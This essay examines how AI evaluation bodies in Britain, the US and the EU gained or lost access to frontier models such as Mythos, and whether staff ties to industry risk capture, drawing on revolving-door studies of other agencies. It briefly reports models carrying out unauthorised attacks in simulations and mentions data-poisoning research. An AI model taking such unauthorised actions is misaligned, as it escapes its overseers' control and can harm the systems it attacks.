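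Rather than wait until August, Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU sources*, the Commission mainly wanted a framework for using the model securely, with ENISA in charge of access. The plan was therefore to give the model to ENISA, not to the office that evaluates models for the EU.

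The June export order shut out all foreigners less than two weeks after the news about ENISA. The order's wording would have covered the British institute as well. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out before a release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than ordinary models, which was some reason for caution, but *Anthropic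 reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) also describes fears of protectionism among American developers.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came two days after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were the models affected, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

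The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, since the American organisations had by then had access to that model for 40 days.

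### Why Britain was first

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained why it chose the UK institute, so its reasons have to be inferred from who got the model, who didn't, and when that changed.

The simplest explanation for the AI Security Institute's access to Mythos is its good record of testing. The institute had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and made its tests harder as models improved, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems like for like. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, singles out this advantage. Anthropic also stood to gain, because its unusual claim that its own product was too dangerous to release would be easier to believe if a government had checked it.

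Former company employees helped to build that record, but there is little sign that their personal contacts got the institute access to Mythos. Its best-known recruits from industry, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are competitors of Anthropic. The EU AI Office had also hired from Google and still did not get Mythos. A better test came in the first week of September, when the institute examined OpenAI's Astra but did not get Mythos 5.1. Its staff was the same in both cases, so something other than their mix of expertise must explain the difference.

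Ties to the security services are a more promising explanation. Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, was running the institute in April, and it already worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A developer sharing a model with dangerous hacking abilities would want the recipient to have secure computers and vetted staff. The Commission's effort to agree a secure framework, with a cybersecurity agency in charge, is consistent with this explanation. But Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence-sharing alliance as Britain and the United States, and neither country's institute received Mythos for testing. Australia's had only just opened, so its case is weak evidence against the explanation. Canada's dates from 2024, which suggests that close intelligence ties were not enough without a team that had run such tests before.

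The British institute regained its access to models after the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The lobbying may have mattered less than this suggests, because the White House had described its request as a matter of testing first and sharing later, and its own reviews may simply have finished. A formal agreement signed by the two countries' institutes in April 2024 covered sharing access to models, but it did not stop the White House from making the request.

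The institute's technical record probably made it the natural choice in April, and its staff's expertise may have been necessary for getting Mythos. By September, the US government's permission mattered more than anything the institute could offer, and that expertise could not preserve access once the US objected. The EU's new powers have not been tested in such a dispute. If the Commission demanded a model that the US government had told a company to withhold, the company would have to disobey one of them.

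### Moves in both directions

Recruitment from industry is easy to document because evaluation bodies often announce it. Besides Irving and Leung, Paul Christiano at the US center and Simon Möller at the EU AI Office had worked for AI companies. Collin Burns lost the top job at the US center because of his link to Anthropic.

Moves out of government receive less publicity. Matt Clifford, who now has a lobbying role at Anthropic, was vice-chair of the UK institute's original advisory board. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, now represents OpenAI in its dealings with the EU, but he left office years before the institute existed. Neither man was an evaluator. Moves by testers matter most for judging the three bodies' independence, but none of the bodies appears to publish where its departing testers go.

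Moves from the UK institute to AI companies could become common, given the institute's short contracts and the companies' much higher pay. Many testers will be looking for work soon after examining their most likely employers' products. This might lead some to go easy on a company. It might also lead them to test harder, because a red-teamer who breaks a company's safeguards in six hours has shown excellent skill to anyone hiring for security. Which effect is stronger would depend on what companies reward, and no one seems to have studied this at the AI institutes.

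The publicly recorded secondments, such as those of national experts to Brussels, are between governments. A tester still paid by an AI company would have a more serious conflict of interest, because the company could recall them. No such case is known at the three bodies, though it is unclear who pays the guest researchers at the US center.

### Hogarth's shares

The conflict rules for Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, are unusually well documented. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out an agreement that took effect when he became chair of the original taskforce in June 2023. Officials found that four of his investments fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his holdings in the first three, and in Faculty, a British AI company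 that officials had not considered a conflict. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and an official who waits for a buyer may profit from events in the meantime, including any he influences. The agreement fixed the price of Hogarth's shares at their value on the day he took the post, so he gained nothing from what happened afterwards. This was expensive for him, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. He told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

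He kept his main job as a partner at the investment firm Plural. The agreement requires him to stay out of Plural's decisions on companies that the institute covers, to withdraw from government purchases involving firms he has a financial interest in, and not to pass on confidential information. It exempts money he holds as a minority, passive investor in a fund, so he may still have a small indirect interest in some AI companies. Outsiders have to trust him on confidentiality, because nobody can easily check whether an investor's judgement draws on something he learned at a government meeting.

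Even with these gaps, the rules dealt with the most obvious problem. Hogarth could not make a large profit from a flattering evaluation of Mythos, as a chair with Anthropic shares could have. Selling shares does not change the beliefs or friendships that led someone to invest in a company, but a rule excluding people with such beliefs or friendships would exclude nearly everyone who knows the industry. The EU's scientific panel makes a similar compromise by barring current employees of AI providers but not former ones.

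### The 2023 criticism of the taskforce

Hogarth's agreement covered only him, and critics also had questions about the others involved. In 2023 The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, investigated the people around the British taskforce. *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, published in Byline Times, raised concerns that members had ties to AI companies and that several had links to effective altruism.

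The company ties varied widely. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and whose investors included two DeepMind founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, Mila, had accepted about $10 million from Google in several grants since 2016. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the department did not reply when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. These ties do not deserve equal weight, because a grant to a university institute gives its director less personal reason to please Google than shares would.

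Most of the links to effective altruism were through Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement. Christiano was one of its technical advisers when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had helped Mila obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The Citizens argued that the taskforce's focus on frontier models drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, and that this suited the large companies.

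Defenders of such appointments reply that few other people had the skills. In 2023, most people who could examine an advanced model had learned how at a few companies or in laboratories that those companies helped to fund. Bengio's case supports this defence, because he was an academic with one of the strongest reputations in the field and his institute still received funding from Google. A rule against any connection to industry would have left very few candidates.

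The shortage of experts justifies asking Christiano or Bengio to help design tests. It is a weaker reason for appointing Clifford, an investor and organiser whose skills were not especially scarce in Whitehall. It also does not excuse poor disclosure. The taskforce promised to apply the department's normal conflict policy to every appointment, but when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, the department did not explain. The department could have published a short version of Hogarth's agreement for each adviser without losing any of them.

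The concern about beliefs is harder to test. People who fear an AI catastrophe will probably favour research on catastrophes, and the UK institute does a lot of it. But the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, before the taskforce had any staff, at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how quickly AI was advancing. If industry helped to set the institute's priorities, it may have done so through him. The government could have heard the same warnings and given its testers the same task even if it had recruited nobody from the companies and no effective altruists.

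### What would count as capture

If companies have captured an evaluation body, its decisions should show signs of it. The clearest sign would be a draft report that was softened after a company objected, without new evidence to justify the change. It would also be persuasive if the body consistently judged companies that its staff had come from or later joined more leniently than independent testers did, or if managers dropped a test that staff had proposed for fear of losing access to models. A tester's past employment at OpenAI would not by itself be evidence of capture, because that experience could equally have made the test better.

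There is no publicly documented case of this kind at the three bodies, and some evidence suggests the opposite. The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. On 28 September 2026, during the White House's request, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. At the time, Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was about to give up her full-time post at the institute. The institute published its October investigation of the unauthorised attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 less than two weeks after reports that it had regained access to new models, when a body afraid of offending its suppliers might have waited.

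Some staff continue to speak publicly after they leave. Irving, by then a former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. The institute itself has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

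Alarming findings are weaker evidence of independence than they appear, though. A report that a model is very good at hacking can help its developer, as the Mythos episode suggests, and some company leaders warn about AI's dangers themselves. Findings that cost a company money would be stronger evidence. There appears to be no public example of the UK institute advising a developer to delay or cancel a release, but it may have done so privately, or may regard such advice as outside its role. Alarming findings also would not rule out the kind of capture critics describe, in which evaluators and companies share a view of which risks matter.

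Joint projects with companies could create more subtle pressure, because researchers who depend on a company for their next paper have another reason to stay on good terms with it. In October 2025 the institute published research with Anthropic on "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model by planting material in its training data. The work needed a partner that trains large models, though the finding that such attacks may be easier than people had thought was not promotional.

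In the United States, the more immediate worry is influence from political officials, who have already ordered a pause in the center's public reports. A company with allies in the White House would not need to persuade the center's scientists. In Brussels, the first signs of capture would probably appear in the private dialogues that the AI Office prefers to formal cases. A company that repeatedly made the same vague promise without receiving a formal request would deserve attention, especially if its competitors had received one for less. The Commission has announced, as an incentive, that firms that sign its Code of Practice can expect fewer requests than those that don't, so a difference between the two groups would not by itself be evidence of capture.

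The lack of documented cases of capture is only mildly reassuring because many relevant records are private. The British institute shares its early findings with the developer, the American center has agreements with companies that have their own secrets to protect, and the EU's case files are confidential. An outside auditor would learn more about capture by comparing first drafts with final reports than by reading a list of staff members' former employers.

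## Studies of expertise mix in other public agencies

AI evaluation bodies are too few and too new for researchers to track many staff across many decisions. Researchers have used older agencies' records to study how lawyers and economists chose competition cases, how central bankers' earlier jobs affected inflation, and how the prospect of private work affected patent examiners and enforcement lawyers. These studies offer stronger evidence that staffing affects what an agency does than any yet available for AI evaluation bodies, but they cover agencies that do different work.

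### Lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its lawyers prepare and argue cases, while its economists work in a separate bureau. In *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980), Robert Katzmann compared how the agency chose its competition cases before and after 1968. Pitofsky reviewed the book in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy* (1981) while he was an FTC commissioner.

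Before 1968 the FTC mostly reacted to letters of complaint, many of them forwarded by members of Congress. The letters led to many small cases, especially about price discrimination, in which a supplier charges competing customers different prices. Price discrimination made up about 89 per cent of the 614 competition cases the agency began between 1960 and 1964, but only 6 per cent of its cases in the late 1970s. By then the FTC was looking for industries with high profits and few competitors, and had brought cases against the largest oil, breakfast cereal and photocopier companies.

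Katzmann traced part of this change to the two professions' careers. Lawyers tended to favour prosecution because their future jobs depended on trial experience, and long cases against whole industries damaged their morale. Economists believed that their reputation and prospects depended on opposing needless interference in markets. They saw little point in protecting small, inefficient businesses from price discrimination. If the agency did sue, they wanted it to try to change an industry's structure.

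Pitofsky agreed that economists had gained influence, that they often opposed the agency's traditional cases, and that their outlook reinforced the move to bigger ones. He doubted that the two professions' career incentives differed so clearly, because many economists were leaving for consulting firms that valued litigation experience.

The timing also suggests other causes. The share of price discrimination cases had already dropped to 57 per cent in 1965–69, a period that fell mostly before the reforms. After 1968 new leaders took over the FTC, which consumer campaigners and the American Bar Association had criticised harshly, and its competition budget doubled and then tripled. *Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*, gives Wilson's view that the FTC's behaviour depended a great deal on who chaired it. Pautler (2015), in *A History of the FTC's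 Bureau of Economics*, likewise writes that the economists' role changed with the preferences of the agency's leaders. Despite working in the bureau for more than 35 years, he warns that an observer "can almost never know why it happened".

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the economists changed how the agency argued about its cases. Officials often settle their differences before putting a proposal to the person in charge, who then never hears the objections. The FTC's economists took their objections to the commissioners, which made lawyers think their proposals through more carefully. Pautler describes the economists as wearing "two hats", because they helped lawyers build cases and also advised the commissioners on whether to bring them.

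The economists could do this partly because of their position in the organisation. According to *Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, the bureau promotes its staff for the quality of their analysis, regardless of how many cases the agency brings. An economist whose promotion depended on pleasing the lawyers would have had less reason to call a case weak. The economists' effect on the FTC therefore came from their independence as well as their training, and a headcount by profession would have shown only their training.

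### Wilson on professional norms

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, argued more generally in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that when officials are free to choose, some of their choices reflect their workload or convictions, and others reflect what members of their profession expect of them, including those who work elsewhere. John DiIulio, a former student of Wilson's, quotes the passage in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012). On this view, an engineer who joins a government agency still cares what other engineers think of the work.

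Wilson had earlier edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), in which nine authors each studied a different regulatory programme. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) identified professional norms as a recurring theme in that book, in chapters that dealt with lawyers, economists, engineers, and health and safety specialists. Wilson concluded that when an agency has a choice, its decision depends heavily on what its executives "learned in college a decade or two earlier".

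He thought that officials were influenced both by their professions and by a desire to avoid whatever their agency regarded as a catastrophe. Drug regulators worried more about approving a harmful drug than about patients who died waiting for a useful one, and airline regulators worried more about the bankruptcy of a major carrier than about high fares. A doctor and a lawyer at the drug regulator could share a fear of approving a harmful drug, since the public might blame either of them. Staff at an AI institute who concentrate on pathogens may likewise be trying to avoid blame for missing one, whatever they studied.

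The nine cases are more useful for showing how professional norms could work than for measuring their effect. Wilson admitted that he and his authors had followed "no particular plan" in choosing the agencies, and DeLong thought the chapters too unsystematic to persuade readers who weren't already inclined to agree. Wilson's argument also applies only where officials have a choice, so a profession's norms may have more effect on how staff run a test than on which subjects a minister orders them to study.

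### Central bankers' earlier careers

Central banks allow a more systematic comparison because they do much the same job in many countries and economists can measure the results. *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition* (Adolph, 2003) collected the career histories of central bankers in twenty rich democracies over half a century. *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (Adolph, 2013) extended the research to developing countries.

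His later essay, *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, summarises the results. Inflation was lower when former private bankers dominated the boards that set monetary policy, and higher when former government officials did. In countries with weak labour movements, such as Britain and the United States, unemployment was also higher under boards of former bankers and lower under boards of former officials. A background that looks like a technical qualification was therefore associated with a choice about who bears the costs of economic policy.

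Adolph gives two reasons. The first is socialisation, in which people who have worked in private banks learn to give more weight to keeping inflation low. The second is ambition. Many central bankers go on to well-paid posts in finance or senior posts in government, and their chances depend on pleasing the people who make those appointments, whom Adolph calls "shadow principals". A conflict-of-interest rule that banned moves to private banks would weaken the ambition but not change the beliefs bankers had already formed.

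Governments appoint central bankers, which makes it harder to tell how much an appointee's background itself affects policy. A government that wants low inflation may pick someone from banking because it expects that person to deliver it, just as the US Commerce Department hired Paul Christiano for tests it had already decided on. The appointee's background would then be a way to carry out the government's wishes as well as an influence in its own right. But Adolph also finds that central bankers' own preferences and ambitions affect policy more where the law gives them greater independence. This is what one would expect if the people themselves matter, because independent central bankers are freer to act on their views.

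### Two theories of the revolving door

The revolving door may affect how officials act through the jobs they hope to get as well as the jobs they have had. Economists have two opposing theories about the effect of future jobs. Under the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, officials go easy on companies, or spend their time making useful contacts, because employers will reward favours and influence. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, officials work harder and enforce the rules more strictly, because a tough record shows the expertise that employers will pay for.

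Both theories assume that officials want to leave for better pay, but they differ on what employers are paying for. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appoint between 10 and 29 per cent more former regulators after a sizeable tightening of the rules that apply to those firms. This timing doesn't settle which theory is right, because tighter rules increase firms' need both for people who understand the rules and for people who can influence the agency.

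### Leniency among patent examiners

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms are mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions but usually scrutinize them little.

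The researchers describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the protection the examiner gives a firm's application, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. The terms η and ε represent the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. If θ is positive, wanting the job leads the examiner to give the firm special treatment, which is how Tabakovic and Wollmann define capture. But η may rise with x. An examiner who admires a firm's work might both approve its applications and want to join it, which would look like capture even if θ were zero.

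They dealt with part of this problem by comparing the same examiner's decisions about different firms, while allowing for differences in the quality of firms' applications. Examiners were still 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them, compared with an average grant rate of 63 per cent. Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them. Firms in the same postal district as the future employer had an advantage of about 5 percentage points, even though they never employed the examiner.

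Two further tests make simple admiration an unlikely explanation. The advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth, and examiners have no obvious reason to admire firms more when the economy is creating jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners had studied, since people often take jobs near their old universities. Examiners who later left for private practice granted more patents to firms near their universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

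The extra patents were also worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. Examiners also required these firms to narrow their claims less. On average, examination added about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, but 11 to 14 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner.

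Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the patent office should stop examiners from leaving. A ban could deter talented people from joining, and the examiners who left had granted patents that received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, excluding those granted to future or likely employers. The results do not imply secret deals either, because an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone they will soon ask for a job.

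### Rigour among enforcement lawyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also loses many lawyers to law firms. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 58 per cent were still at the SEC and 31 per cent had joined private law firms.

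The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC personally charged the company's chief executive. Charging an executive is a useful sign of toughness because it antagonises influential people who could harm a lawyer's prospects. In cases involving damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won more in damages than their colleagues did. The two groups did not differ overall on the other two measures.

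The pattern was clearer among lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4 per cent more likely. This supports the human capital hypothesis, because knowledge of the SEC is worth most to these firms. These firms also have the most to gain from a friendly official, so the rent-seeking hypothesis predicted weaker enforcement.

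Talent could explain some of this, since the best lawyers may both win bigger cases and get better offers. The results held after accounting for lawyers' law schools, experience and likelihood of leaving. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, or when their future employers had many former SEC staff, both situations where contacts would be especially valuable.

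The study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring, which is its largest gap. A lawyer could do a company a much bigger favour by dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached court. As a partial check, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no sign of greater leniency. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still judged the research inconclusive on whether departures had weakened SEC enforcement.

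### Why the two results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treats different firms, while deHaan and colleagues compare lawyers with each other. Someone can be rigorous in general and still lenient towards one firm, as the citation figures suggest many patent examiners were.

The employers also wanted different things. A patent firm benefits when an examiner approves its clients' applications, and the examiner's name is on the cover sheet of every decision the firm receives. A firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits from hiring the toughest SEC lawyer it has faced. Court cases are public, so a future employer can see how well the lawyer did, but one weak patent among thousands is easy to miss. Officials therefore seem most likely to be lenient where a decision directly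 helps a future employer and few others will check it, and most likely to be rigorous where future employers can see good work.

### Cultural capture

The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea of "cultural capture" to help explain why American regulators were so permissive towards banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In his account, regulators can come to see the world as the industry does, even without a job offer, while sincerely believing that they serve the public. They are more likely to accept an argument from people they see as part of their own group, people whose wealth or intellect they admire, and people they know socially. These influences matter most when a subject is complex and the evidence is unclear, because the regulator then has less to go on besides the speaker's reputation.

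Cultural capture is hard to prove, since a regulator who agrees with a bank may have heard a good argument. Researchers can test part of the idea by comparing the decisions of regulators who came from the industry with the decisions of those who didn't. Adolph's work on socialisation among central bankers suggests that the two groups do decide differently. Two studies of the Federal Communications Commission, by Gormley in 1979 and Cohen in 1986, found that commissioners with industry experience took the industry's side more often, but deHaan and colleagues, who report these findings, add that the effect is hard to separate from the commissioners' party loyalties. In their own data, SEC lawyers from private law firms were neither tougher nor softer than the others.

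The difference may arise because central bankers and communications commissioners set policy, whereas a trial lawyer takes over a case after the SEC has decided to bring charges. Beliefs acquired in an earlier job can more easily affect an open question, such as how much inflation to tolerate, than a claim for damages. If this explanation is right, cultural capture at an AI institute would be more likely to affect which risks it studies than how it scores a hacking test.

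### What carries over to AI evaluation bodies

Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and central bankers make or carry out decisions with direct legal or economic force, while the British and American AI institutes test and advise. A lenient tester could not grant a company anything, but could give up on an attack early, leave out an awkward test or describe a weakness mildly. Credit rating analysts are a closer comparison because they also publish assessments that bind nobody. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research by Cornaggia and colleagues showing that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, though the effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation. So people who only give opinions can also be tempted to favour a future employer. However, rating agencies are private businesses, and their ratings affect a company's borrowing costs more directly than most AI evaluations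 do.

Private work might double a patent examiner's pay, which is a much smaller temptation than the pay AI companies offer. An AI tester can also easily guess which few companies might make an offer, while an examiner has many possible employers.

Whether this incentive encourages rigour or leniency probably depends on the task. Finding weaknesses resembles the SEC lawyers' work because the developer sees the results, which should encourage rigour. Deciding how to describe a weakness in public is more like examining a patent, because a mild description helps the company, and outsiders without access to the model can't easily check it. An evaluator could therefore test a model rigorously but still describe its weaknesses too mildly in public.

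The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI institutes. The patent office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random within each specialism, and each examiner decides many of them alone. AI institutes work in teams, choose which models to examine and publish a few dozen items a year at most. They also have no equivalent of patent citations to show years later which evaluations were good. Even if testers were as lenient as patent examiners, a researcher could not detect it with the same method.

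The research on professions is most relevant to the EU AI Office's case teams. If their lawyers and technology specialists behave like the FTC's staff, they will disagree about which cases are worth bringing. The outcome will then depend on whether the specialists can take an objection past the case team to the decision-makers. The office's new scientific adviser could give them a way to do this.

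Adolph's results on independence suggest that expertise should matter less at the US center than at a central bank, because the White House has chosen the center's subjects and paused its reports. Any effect would be easier to find in decisions that politicians leave to staff, such as how to design a test.

The FTC's early history also suggests that staff expertise may explain less of an agency's work than it appears to. President Woodrow Wilson first wanted the FTC to be a body of experts that would investigate industries and report the facts, much as the British institute now does with AI models. Congress added enforcement powers before the agency opened in 1915, and by the mid-1920s, according to Pautler, enforcement dominated its work. If Parliament gives the British institute the power to inspect AI companies, casework may displace research there too. The institute would then employ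 more lawyers and publish fewer papers, but the new law would have caused both changes.
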